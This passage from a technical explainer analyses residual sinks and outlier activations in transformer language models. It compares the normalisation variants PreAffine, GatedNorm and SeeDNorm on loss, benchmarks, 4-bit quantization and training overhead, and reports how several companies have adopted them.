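Adam probably explains why the median falls faster than the largest values. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients behind the large dimensions were about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay. After AdamW's scaling, they were strong enough, while the push on randomly chosen dimensions stayed close to zero. Weight decay can therefore shrink the ordinary dimensions while Adam sustains the large ones. This doesn't explain why some large dimensions later collapse and others survive, because both groups received similar pushes.

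Few comparable measurements exist for residual sinks. The closest come from the 24.6-billion-parameter model in which Qiu and colleagues found a residual sink. The model's outliers grew quickly early in training and shrank gradually as the learning rate fell. Qiu and colleagues did not vary weight decay, so whether it caused the decline is unknown.

Weight decay may also promote outliers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* argues that long training with weight decay makes SwiGLU's two input matrices more alike, which amplifies outliers. The overall effect of weight decay on a residual sink therefore needs to be tested directly.

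### The size of the whole vector

According to the bound on J, the damping depends on RMS(h), so it shouldn't matter which dimensions make the vector long. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large dimensions one at a time and multiplying the gradient at the sink token by the token's RMS. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest dimension changed the RMS by only about 5%, so the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient hadn't changed.

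In a more convincing experiment, they doubled the weights that write to the largest dimension, and in a separate copy of the model they scaled up the top 16 dimensions until the RMS had risen by the same amount. Over the next 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess RMS in the first model and 71% in the second. Training therefore seemed to respond to the overall RMS rather than to the largest dimension in particular.

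Late in training, a few dimensions can make up nearly all of the sink token's squared length. In Pythia-410m, the top three dimensions' share grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. Removing one residual sink may have little lasting effect if other dimensions can grow to replace it.

### Comparing the forward and backward accounts

Qiu and colleagues explain large dimensions by their effect on the forward pass, where a sink shrinks the other dimensions, while Chen, Lin and Yao point to the backward pass, where a large vector damps gradients. These explanations are compatible because a longer vector has both effects, by the same factor. They could also apply to different outliers, with damping causing spikes at the first token and rescaling causing dimensions that are large everywhere.

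The forward account has one advantage, which is that training has a direct way to find the solution. If c is the value in the sink dimension, the effect of changing it on another output is

∂y(j)/∂c = −g(j) · h(j) · c / (d · RMS(h)³)

If smaller outputs would lower the loss, gradient descent can enlarge c. While c is small compared with the length of the whole vector, the gradient on c is proportional to c, so dimensions that start out larger grow faster. This might help explain why the ranking of dimensions by size settles early, though nobody seems to have tested it. The backward account needs a less direct mechanism, because smaller gradients don't themselves lower the loss. The forward account is also incomplete, because Qiu and colleagues leave open why smaller outputs would help a model.

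An experiment like the gradient-only version of V-scale could distinguish between the two accounts of residual sinks. It would train models from scratch with gated attention, to keep massive activations small, and change the effect of RMSNorm in only the forward or only the backward pass. One version would leave the forward pass unchanged but multiply the gradients returning to the other dimensions by 1/√(1 − r²) to cancel the sink's damping. Another would exclude the largest persistent dimensions from the forward denominator but multiply the returning gradients by √(1 − r²) to keep the damping.

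| Model | Can a sink shrink the other dimensions? | Can a sink damp gradients? | Forward account predicts | Backward account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Sink | Sink |
| Damping cancelled | Yes | No | Sink | No sink |
| Rescaling removed | No | Yes | No sink | Sink |

Neither altered model would train on the true gradients of its loss, which might cause problems of its own. A useful control would shuffle the same multipliers between tokens before applying them to the gradients. If residual sinks formed in both altered models, neither effect would be necessary for them, and the optimiser or the content the dimension carries would become the more likely explanation.

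## Replacing the sink with a learned vector or a gate

If residual sinks form because they rescale the other dimensions, a model with a more direct way to rescale them should not need sinks, and its loss should not rise. Qiu and colleagues built two replacements. PreAffine keeps the large value inside the normalisation, and GatedNorm multiplies the normalised output by a learned gate. Both lower the largest activations without raising the loss, so they are better evidence for outlier-driven rescaling than the models without normalisation or with clipping. A third method, SeeDNorm, comes from separate work on normalisation and gives a model similar abilities, but its effect on sinks is unknown.

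### PreAffine

PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm:

PreAffineRMSNorm(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

Here x is a token's residual-stream vector (h in earlier sections), λ₁ is the learned vector, and ⊙ means multiplying dimension by dimension. Each output is then

y(j) = g(j) · λ₁(j) · h(j) / RMS(λ₁ ⊙ h)

A large λ₁ in one dimension increases the denominator and shrinks all the other dimensions, because λ₁ is applied before the division. Each entry of the ordinary gain g can change only its own dimension, since g is applied afterward.

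In the earlier example, 999 dimensions have size 1, and a sink of 100 reduces them to 0.30 after RMSNorm. If λ₁ is 10 in the sink dimension and 1 elsewhere, a value of 10 in the stream has the same effect:

1. The residual stream holds 10 in the sink dimension and 1 in the others.
2. λ₁ raises the 10 to 100 and leaves the others at 1.
3. RMSNorm divides by 3.32, which gives 30.2 and 0.30.
4. A gain of 0.004 on the sink reduces the 30.2 to 0.12.

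The next layer receives the same input as before, but the 100 exists only during the normalisation. Qiu and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless, and the formula confirms this. One can take any trained pre-norm model, divide everything that writes to the sink dimension by 10, and set λ₁ to 10 there in every RMSNorm. The predictions stay the same. (If the model reuses its embeddings as the output matrix, the final gain on that dimension also has to rise tenfold.)

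Training can go beyond this conversion because each RMSNorm has its own λ₁. A constant sink has the same value in every layer it passes through, but separate λ₁ vectors let one layer shrink the other dimensions a lot and the next hardly at all.

In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine cut the peak activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss by 0.003. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the stream no longer had any persistently large dimensions, but λ₁ reached 7.19 in dimension 1326, where the ordinary gain was 0.06. The outlier now appeared inside the normalisation, and the small gain after it resembles the one that scales down an ordinary sink.

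However, a multiplier of 7.19 has little effect by itself. The model has 2,048 dimensions, so if dimension 1326 were no larger than the others in the stream, multiplying it by 7.19 would shrink the others by only about 1% after RMSNorm. To halve them, dimension 1326 would have to be about 11 times their size in the stream, compared with 78 times without PreAffine. The stream therefore probably still has some moderately large dimensions, unless the rescaling in this model is weak.

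Dimension 1326 also seems to be scaled down less than the sink in the baseline. If 7.19 and 0.06 come from the same layer, their product is 0.43, and a dimension 11 times as large as the others would reach the next layer at nearly 5 times their size. With the baseline's lowest gain of 0.004, a sink 78 times as large as the other dimensions would reach the next layer at about a third of their size. Dimension 1326 could also carry some content, although the next layer's weights might still suppress it.

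### GatedNorm

GatedNorm leaves RMSNorm as it is and adds a small network after it:

y = RMSNorm(x)

y′ = σ(W_up · swish(W_down · y)) ⊙ y

The matrix W_down reduces the normalised vector to 16 numbers in these experiments. Swish, which multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, makes the calculation nonlinear. W_up then expands the 16 numbers into one for each dimension, and the sigmoid σ turns each into a gate between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies its dimension of y.

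In the example without a sink, RMSNorm leaves the other dimensions at 1.00. A gate of 0.30 reduces them to the size they would have with a sink of 100, and the sigmoid produces that gate from an input of only −0.85. Like the scaling from a sink, the gates can differ between tokens. They can also differ between dimensions, whereas a sink shrinks all the other dimensions by the same factor.

With 2,048 dimensions, the two matrices together have 2 × 2,048 × 16 = 65,536 parameters. The model has 28 layers with two normalisations each, so the total is 56 × 65,536, or about 3.7 million, which is about 0.2% of 2 billion parameters. The paper gives the right total but lists the share as 2%. The team narrowed the feed-forward layers slightly to keep the model the same size.

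The table lists every small model to which Qiu and colleagues added either method. The hybrid model has one softmax-attention layer for every three linear-attention layers.

| Starting model | Added method | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | PreAffine | 2,800 → 640 | 1.957 → 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GLU | PreAffine | 800 → 150 | 1.955 → 1.952 |
| Gated attention | GatedNorm | 2,800 → 430 | 1.957 → 1.951 |
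| Gated attention, GLU | GatedNorm | 800 → 280 | 1.955 → 1.948 |
| Linear attention | GatedNorm | 510 → 110 | 1.933 → 1.929 |
| Hybrid, gated attention | GatedNorm | 1,100 → 780 | 1.921 → 1.918 |

Each of these improvements in loss is small enough to be chance, given the variation between random seeds that Kanavalau and colleagues found. But the loss fell in all six comparisons, so at least the methods don't seem to do harm. The peaks also fell in all six, though by very different amounts. GatedNorm lowered the peak more than PreAffine did when the model used SwiGLU, but less when it used GLU.

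None of the starting models uses ordinary, ungated softmax attention, so the results don't show whether GatedNorm would help a model that still has strong attention sinks and massive activations.

With GatedNorm, training no longer gives any dimension a tiny gain, which is further evidence that GatedNorm makes the sink unnecessary. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model with GatedNorm, the gain farthest from 1 was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the baseline. The paper calls these figures deviations from 1, but 0.004 is the baseline's lowest gain. A deviation of 0.004 would mean that every gain was almost exactly 1.

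However, the gates could take over some of the muting. Qiu and colleagues observed that dimensions with large normalised values tend to get smaller gates. A dimension with a gain of 0.73 and a typical gate of 0.01 would contribute very little, so one has to multiply the gain by the gate before concluding that a dimension is not muted.

### One gate per token or one per dimension

Qiu and colleagues also tried a single gate for each token, which multiplies all the token's dimensions by the same number. For both kinds of gate, they compared the sigmoid with tanh, SiLU (also called swish), and no activation function.

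| Function that produces the gate | One gate per dimension | One gate per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Weaker sinks and the best loss | Sinks about as weak, loss close to the baseline |
| Tanh, SiLU or none | Outliers behave unstably in training | Training diverges |

The single sigmoid gate is the most informative of these for explaining sinks. Apart from muting itself, a residual sink only multiplies the other dimensions of a layer's input by √(1 − r²), which is one number per token. When a single gate supplies such a number directly, the sinks weaken, as one would expect if they form because of this rescaling. The gate is a cleaner test than DyT because RMSNorm stays in place and the loss hardly changes.

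The single gate improves the loss very little, presumably because the sink already provided that rescaling. The better loss with one gate per dimension must then come mostly from scaling each dimension separately, which a sink can't do. So the lower loss with GatedNorm is not evidence that sinks were hurting the model's performance.

This experiment doesn't distinguish between the forward and backward accounts from the previous section. A gate of 0.30 shrinks both the layer's input and the gradient that passes back through it, just as a sink does, so it could replace a sink under either account.

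It is also unclear whether fixed gains could have had the same effect, because Qiu and colleagues don't report how much the gates vary between tokens.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's success to its limited range and its fine control near zero. A limited range can't be the full explanation, since tanh has one too. Tanh, SiLU and the identity also differ from the sigmoid because they give 0 for an input of 0 and can become negative. If the gate's weights start small and nothing else in the formula changes, these gates nearly erase the layer's input at the start of training and can later reverse its sign. The sigmoid starts at about 0.5 and stays positive. Adding 1 to the tanh gate would be a simple test of this explanation.

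### Adding a gate to DyT

DyT prevents one dimension from rescaling another, so if the explanation is right, a gate should help a DyT model much more than an RMSNorm model. With gated attention, DyT reached a loss of 2.041. Adding a gate like GatedNorm's after each DyT layer lowered the loss to 1.969.

The paper describes this as narrowing the gap from 0.084 to 0.018, but the two figures use different comparison models. The first is measured from gated attention with RMSNorm (1.957) and the second from the same model with GatedNorm (1.951). If both are measured from 1.957, the gap falls from 0.084 to 0.012.

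The gate lowered the DyT model's loss by 0.072, 12 times the 0.006 improvement it gave the RMSNorm model. This difference is far larger than one would expect from chance, and is good evidence that DyT lacked something the gate could provide. The obvious candidate is rescaling that adapts to the token. W_down takes every dimension as input, so one dimension can again affect the others through the gate. This didn't require large values, since the peak activation was still only 53, compared with 32 without the gate.

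But the gate may have helped the DyT model more because that model was poorly tuned. Zhu and colleagues' DyT models matched RMSNorm without such gates at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Adding the gate to one of their well-tuned models would test this. If the loss barely changed, the 0.072 would mostly be due to the poor tuning.

### SeeDNorm

*SeeDNorm*, which a team at ByteDance published at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, starts from a different problem, which is that RMSNorm discards the length of its input. SeeDNorm keeps some of this information by adding a term to the gain that depends on the unnormalised vector:

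y(j) = [g(j) + α(j) · tanh(h · β)] · h(j) / RMS(h)

Here α and β are learned vectors. The product h · β is a single number per token, and tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Training starts with every g at 1 and β at zero, so the layer begins as an ordinary RMSNorm.

Suppose h · β is 0.5 for a token, and g is 1 and α is −0.5 in every dimension. The term in brackets is 0.77. It falls to 0.62 if the whole vector doubles, and to 0.50 if the vector becomes ten times as long, so the output now depends on the input vector's length. If h · β is zero, changing the length has no such effect, because SeeDNorm detects length only along β.

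GatedNorm's gate reads the vector after RMSNorm has removed its length, but a constant dimension could supply that information. If one dimension stays at 5 and the other 999 have size 1, the constant dimension's normalised value is 4.9. When the others double, that value drops to 2.5, and the gate can respond to the change. A value of 5 shrinks the others by only about 1%, so it barely acts as a sink. A model with GatedNorm might therefore keep a persistent dimension, much smaller than a sink, as a reference for length, though no published measurements test this.

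*SeeDNorm* compares the methods on the OLMoE and OLMo2 designs. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, while OLMo2 is dense and uses all its weights for every token.

| Model | Training tokens | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with SeeDNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1.3B | 500 billion | 2.922 | 2.900 | −0.022 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1 trillion | 2.644 | 2.631 | −0.013 |
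| OLMo2-550M | 400 billion | 3.011 | 3.008 | −0.003 |
| OLMo2-1B | 500 billion | 2.884 | 2.879 | −0.005 |

DyT reached 2.968 in OLMoE-1.3B, 0.046 worse than RMSNorm. SeeDNorm's larger gains in the mixture-of-experts models may come from the routing. *SeeDNorm* suggests that the inputs to each normalisation vary more in these models because different tokens pass through different experts.

The paper doesn't report peak activations or any search for residual sinks. In principle, SeeDNorm could replace a sink, since it can shrink all the dimensions of a token together when α is proportional to g. Whether it learns to do this in training is unknown and can't be inferred from the lower loss.

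In SeeDNorm's ablations, replacing the vector α with a single number gave a loss of 2.909, which kept more than half of the improvement over RMSNorm. A single number per token therefore helped here, whereas the single gate of Qiu and colleagues barely improved the loss. The two are not quite equivalent, because a single α adds the same amount to every gain and so rescales all dimensions equally only if the gains are equal. SeeDNorm's gains can also depend on the length, which might be why it helps.

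The choice of function also mattered in SeeDNorm, which failed to converge with the unbounded functions GeLU and swish but worked with sigmoid and tanh. Tanh worked best, although it was unstable as a gate in GatedNorm. SeeDNorm adds the tanh to a gain that starts at 1, so the layer's input doesn't initially vanish. This fits the idea that the failed gates started too close to zero.

### Choosing a method

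PreAffine is the smallest change if the main goal is to reduce the values in the residual stream. It adds 2,048 parameters per normalisation at a width of 2,048, and it is the only one of these methods that can be applied to an already trained model with simple arithmetic. It keeps the large value inside the normalisation, so it doesn't stop the model from relying on outliers.

GatedNorm is the better choice for that purpose because it has the most direct evidence of weakening residual sinks, though it slows training slightly. A single gate per token is more useful for research on why sinks form, since it changes only the overall scale. SeeDNorm is worth trying when the aim is a lower loss, especially in a mixture-of-experts model. It adds only 4,096 parameters per normalisation at the same width and runs about as fast as RMSNorm if its operations run as a single GPU program. It is still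 untested as a way to remove sinks.

After training, a lower peak activation is not enough to show that the sink has gone. The following checks cover the main ways in which it could remain:

1. Repeat the search for persistent dimensions in every layer. Report both kurtosis and persistence, as Vemula does, because a sink can shrink a lot and still rank first in every layer.
2. With PreAffine, calculate the sink share from λ₁ ⊙ h as well as from h. The first shows how much the dimension still rescales the others, and the second shows how much of the outlier remains in the stream.
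3. Multiply each gain by the typical gate, or by λ₁, to see whether the next layer still receives very little from some dimension.
4. Compare the gains across layers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* found that gains tend to grow with depth, and do so more strongly in RMSNorm layers that directly follow a gate. Gating in one place could therefore enlarge activations in another.
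5. Measure how much the gates vary between tokens. If they hardly vary, try replacing them with fixed gains.

Any claim of better performance needs repeated runs and more than one model size. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 changes to a standard transformer under one training recipe. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes improved average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by more than chance could explain, after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the two, a different arrangement of the normalisation layers, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

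The study didn't include PreAffine, GatedNorm or SeeDNorm, but two of its results are relevant. Gated attention combined with query and key normalisation did not improve on the baseline by more than chance would explain. LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by a learned vector, reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so even a small learned vector can make a model less accurate.

Zhao and colleagues treat improvements below about 0.5 points as noise. *SeeDNorm* reports average improvements of 0.6 and 0.8 points for the two OLMoE models on its own benchmarks, which would be just above the noise if scores on those benchmarks vary as much between seeds. Loss alone can also mislead, since replacing softmax with a sigmoid in attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points. Only changes to attention produced a mismatch that large, but it is a good reason to run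 benchmarks before adopting a new gate.

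## Checking the replacements in larger models and at 4-bit precision

Most of the evidence for PreAffine and GatedNorm so far comes from the training loss of models with about 2 billion parameters, which may not predict how well they work in larger models. Besides the rearranged normalisation already mentioned, Zhao and colleagues found two more changes that passed their tests at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train at 3 billion. With one, a modified softmax, the size of the gradients rose from 27 to 1,578 within 1,600 steps before the run broke down. Ranking models by loss can also give the wrong order. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a model with 80 billion parameters, compared a ranking of models by loss on held-out training text with a ranking by benchmark scores. The agreement score was only 42%, compared with 94% when Yandex measured the loss on a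 selected set of code.

### Benchmark scores

Qiu and colleagues also trained two larger mixture-of-experts models. The first has 7.4 billion parameters, 1.7 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The second, the 24.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, has 2.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Both use softmax attention in every fourth layer and linear attention in the rest. The table gives the average score over eleven benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability.

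| Version | 7.4 billion parameters | 24.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only (baseline) | 41.73 | 52.71 |
| With PreAffine | 42.85 | 52.99 |
| With GatedNorm | 43.11 | 54.79 |

GatedNorm raised the average score by 1.38 points in the smaller model and 2.08 in the larger one. Ten of the eleven scores went up in both models, and the eleventh, on a multilingual knowledge test, fell by less than half a point.

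MATH, a set of advanced mathematics problems, explains much of the difference between the two gains. The larger model's MATH score rose from 53.92 to 62.70, which accounts for 0.8 of its 2.08-point average gain. The other ten benchmarks rose by 1.4 points on average in both models. The abstract's "average gain of 2 points" therefore holds only for the larger model, and only because of its unusually large improvement on MATH.

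A gain of 1.4 points is well above the 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues treat as noise, although their benchmarks and models were different. The extra parameters can't explain the gain, since the gates add only about 3 million to the 24.6 billion. The main weakness is that Qiu and colleagues report one training run per version. All eleven scores come from the same pair of runs, so the ten improvements aren't independent.

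The evidence for PreAffine is weaker. Its gain was 1.12 points in the smaller model but only 0.28 in the larger one, where six scores rose and five fell.

### Peak activation during training

In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the baseline's peak activation rises early and declines gradually, as described earlier. With PreAffine, the peak also surges, but only within the first 10% of training, and then drops quickly. With GatedNorm, it stays low throughout training. Qiu and colleagues report a peak of 1,960 for the baseline and 988 with PreAffine.

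They suggest that PreAffine's learned multiplier is too small at first to do the rescaling, so the model relies on large values in the residual stream until the multiplier has grown. One could test this by starting the multiplier in one dimension at about 7, close to the largest value it reached in training. If they are right, the surge should shrink.

GatedNorm's advantage in loss became clear only in the middle and later stages of training, so a short trial could miss it.

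### Why one large value harms 4-bit storage

For their W4A4 test, Qiu and colleagues used NVIDIA's FP4 format, in which a number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of numbers shares a scale, set so that the largest magnitude in the group maps to 6.

If the largest number in a group is 1.2, the scale is 0.2, and the available magnitudes are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2. If another number in the group is 30, the scale becomes 5. The smallest nonzero magnitude is then 2.5, and any magnitude below 1.25 rounds to zero.

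| Original value | Stored when the largest is 1.2 | Stored when the largest is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.3 | 0 |

The damage is limited to the values that share a scale. Qiu and colleagues group the weights in blocks of 16. For activations, they compute a scale for each token, but it is unclear whether they also divide each token's vector into blocks. One large value would affect 15 other dimensions if they use blocks of 16 here too, or all 2,047 others if they don't divide the vector.

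Rounding to low precision is more likely to do damage inside the feed-forward layer that writes a residual sink than at the sink itself. Low-precision schemes usually round the inputs to matrix multiplications and keep the residual stream in a more precise format. A small gain may already have shrunk the sink before it reaches a matrix. In the earlier example, a sink of 100 arrives as 0.12 and the other dimensions as 0.30, which is harmless. But the feed-forward layer's large internal values go into its last matrix without passing through an RMSNorm first.

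### Results at 4 bits

Qiu and colleagues rounded the 24.6-billion-parameter models after training, with and without SmoothQuant, which divides a large activation dimension by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. With a constant of 10, an activation of 30 and a weight of 0.1 become 3 and 1, and their product is still 3. They set the constants using 4,096 sample sequences.

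| Version | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.71 | 50.89 (−1.82) | 51.23 (−1.48) |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 (−3.15) | 50.23 (−2.76) |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 (−1.36) | 53.56 (−1.23) |

GatedNorm gives the best 4-bit model, but mostly because it was already the best at 16 bits. Its lead over the baseline grows from 2.08 points to 2.54 after rounding, or to 2.33 with SmoothQuant, so better resistance to rounding accounts for less than half a point of that lead.

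Nearly all of that comes from MGSM, a set of multilingual school mathematics problems. The baseline lost 7.4 points on it and GatedNorm lost 2.9. (Qiu and colleagues describe the losses of the other versions as nearly 10 points, but the losses in their table range from 6.7 to 8.9.) On the other ten benchmarks, the average loss was 1.26 points for the baseline and 1.21 for GatedNorm. With SmoothQuant, GatedNorm lost 0.99 and the baseline lost 0.95. This is weak evidence that GatedNorm makes a model more robust to rounding, and confirming it would take repeated runs.

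PreAffine scored slightly above the baseline before quantization but below it at 4 bits. Without SmoothQuant, all eleven of its scores fell. Moving an outlier from the residual stream into a learned multiplier therefore doesn't protect a model against rounding. This makes sense because quantization rounds the input to the next matrix, and PreAffine can produce exactly the same input as an ordinary sink does.

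That would explain a tie, but not why PreAffine did worse. One possible reason is that its large dimension is less muted than the baseline's sink, as the gains in the previous section suggest. Recording the inputs to each matrix in both models would show whether this is the cause.

At 8 bits, Qiu and colleagues saw only minor changes, so these differences matter mainly for more aggressive compression.

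### Training time

GatedNorm slows training, though less so in wider models. In a test of eight-layer models, the overhead was 8.1% at a width of 2,048, 5.9% at 4,096 and 3.6% at 8,192.

The gates need little arithmetic. At width d, two gates per layer take about 64d multiplications per token, compared with roughly 12d² for the layer's other matrices. At a width of 2,048, that is under 0.3%. Most of the 8.1% must therefore come from launching several small GPU operations and moving data between them. Combining these operations into one GPU program, as Qiu and colleagues did for PreAffine, might remove much of the overhead.

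They also give lower figures for their full models, about 5% for the 2-billion-parameter model and under 3% for the mixture-of-experts models, where communication between GPUs already takes up much of each training step.

### GigaChat's adoption of GatedNorm

The Russian bank Sber uses GatedNorm in GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active. IT Brief UK covered its release in July 2026. The model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, gives attention sinks and residual sinks as the reason for using GatedNorm. Sber believes large models stabilise themselves by routing much of their signal through one token or feature, which is hard to control and can add noise.

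Sber changed the gate from σ to 2σ, so it starts near 1 instead of 0.5 and barely changes the layer's input at first. The doubled gate can also enlarge a dimension by up to a factor of 2, which the original can't do.

Sber trained GigaChat with GatedNorm in 8-bit precision at every stage, so GatedNorm can work at this scale and precision. But Sber published no comparison without the gate. GigaChat also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and it differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much GatedNorm helped.

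### Yandex's trial

Yandex tested GatedNorm as a fix for a loss spike, rather than for residual sinks as such, and chose something else. In a preliminary run, the outputs of the feed-forward experts had grown rapidly and the loss had jumped. Smaller models had not shown this instability, but the team could reproduce it with little compute by removing layers while keeping the full width and the same number of active experts per token.

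*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes these attempts to fix it:

| Change | Effect on stability | Effect on benchmarks or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes to expert routing | Still unstable | One improved benchmarks, so Yandex kept it |
| Clipping inside SwiGLU | Not reported | Worse benchmarks |
| GatedNorm | Smaller activations, but outliers remained | Not reported |
| GatedNorm, with GLU instead of SwiGLU | Stable activations | Worse benchmarks |
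| GatedNorm with attention residuals | Stable activations | No observed loss in performance, but about 5% slower |
| Penalty on expert outputs | Stable training | No observed loss in performance and none of the gate's slowdown |

The team gated every normalisation except those on queries and keys, because its linear attention needs keys of length 1.

The GLU result conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' results in small models, where GLU did at least as well as SwiGLU once gates were present. Qiu and colleagues compared training loss, while Yandex looked at benchmarks, and the models also differ greatly in size. Yandex gives no scores for the individual attempts, so it is hard to judge how serious the disagreement is.

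Attention residuals replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. A softmax sets the weights separately for each token. Yandex kept attention residuals in the final model for their other benefits, but they can also create outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added them to three existing models through further training. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the largest activation rose from under 5 to as much as 28.

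They attribute this to the second softmax. Its weights must add up to one, so the model has to put weight on some layer even when no earlier output is useful. Adding 1 to the denominators of both softmaxes, and linking the two, reduced the largest activation by 82% on average across the three models. The outliers under attention residuals are compatible with Yandex's result, since Yandex trained from scratch and used attention residuals together with gates. But they mean that attention residuals alone are not a dependable remedy for outliers.

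### The penalty on expert outputs

The method that Yandex adopted adds a term to the training loss. Let x(i, j) be dimension j of the expert layer's output for token i. The penalty averages a squared logarithm over B tokens:

z(i) = log Σⱼ e^x(i, j)

L = (1/B) · Σᵢ z(i)²

Yandex averages L over the expert layers, multiplies it by a small constant and adds it to the ordinary loss. The gradient on each value is

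∂L/∂x(i, j) = (2/B) · z(i) · softmax(x(i))ⱼ

The softmax factor concentrates nearly all of the gradient on the largest positive values. Suppose an output has 2,048 dimensions, all zero except one at 30. Then z is about 30, the token's penalty is about 900, and practically all of the gradient falls on that dimension. If that dimension is −30 instead, z is 7.6 and the penalty is 58, almost the same as if every dimension were zero. The gradient on that dimension is practically zero because e^−30 is so small.

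The penalty therefore only partly addresses residual sinks. A negative sink rescales the other dimensions as much as a positive one, but the penalty would barely limit it. The penalty also acts on what each expert layer adds, whereas a sink can build up from small additions in many layers. Neither limitation mattered much for Yandex, which aimed to stop the expert outputs from growing.

### Normalising what each layer adds

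Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November 2026, describes another way to keep the residual stream small. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and combines three measures:

- **Gated attention.** Large outliers appeared after the attention layers even when the model normalised queries and keys. The attention gates start at about 0.08, so attention initially adds very little.
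- **Output normalisation.** RMSNorm acts on each layer's output as well as its input. The output gains start at 1/√52, or 0.14, because the model has 52 layers.
- **Depth-scaled residuals.** The model divides the running sum by the square root of the number of outputs in it.

Each of Beam's 52 layers contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the third measure counts these separately. If h(t) is the output of part t, the stream after n parts is

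x(n) = (1/√n) · Σₜ h(t)

If the outputs are all the same size and point in unrelated directions, their sum grows in proportion to √n, and the division cancels that growth.

A residual sink breaks the second assumption. If each of n parts adds the same value c to one dimension, that dimension reaches n·c/√n = √n·c. After 104 parts it is about 10 times c, while the unrelated content has not grown. Depth-scaled residuals keep the numbers in the stream small, but they don't change how much the sink rescales the other dimensions, because the division shrinks the whole vector equally and such changes don't affect RMSNorm's output.

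Output normalisation does more to limit a sink, since it caps what any one part can write. With a width of 5,120, a single normalised value can't exceed √5,120, or about 72, which the starting gain of 0.14 reduces to about 10. But training can raise the gains, and even a value of 10 can dominate a vector whose other entries are small. Attention sinks also persisted in the similar design that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026.

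Arcee made similar choices for its 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists gated attention and a depth-scaled version of the same two-sided normalisation. Neither company has published a comparison with GatedNorm, and finding out whether residual sinks remain would require measuring the sink share in both models.

Reflection's method for testing design changes would also suit GatedNorm. The team trains each proposed change at several sizes, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and calculates how much compute the unchanged design would need to reach the same loss. It treats differences under 5% as noise and has found results below 500 million active parameters to be of little use. A gate that slows training by 3% to 8% would have to save at least that much compute to be worth adding on loss alone.
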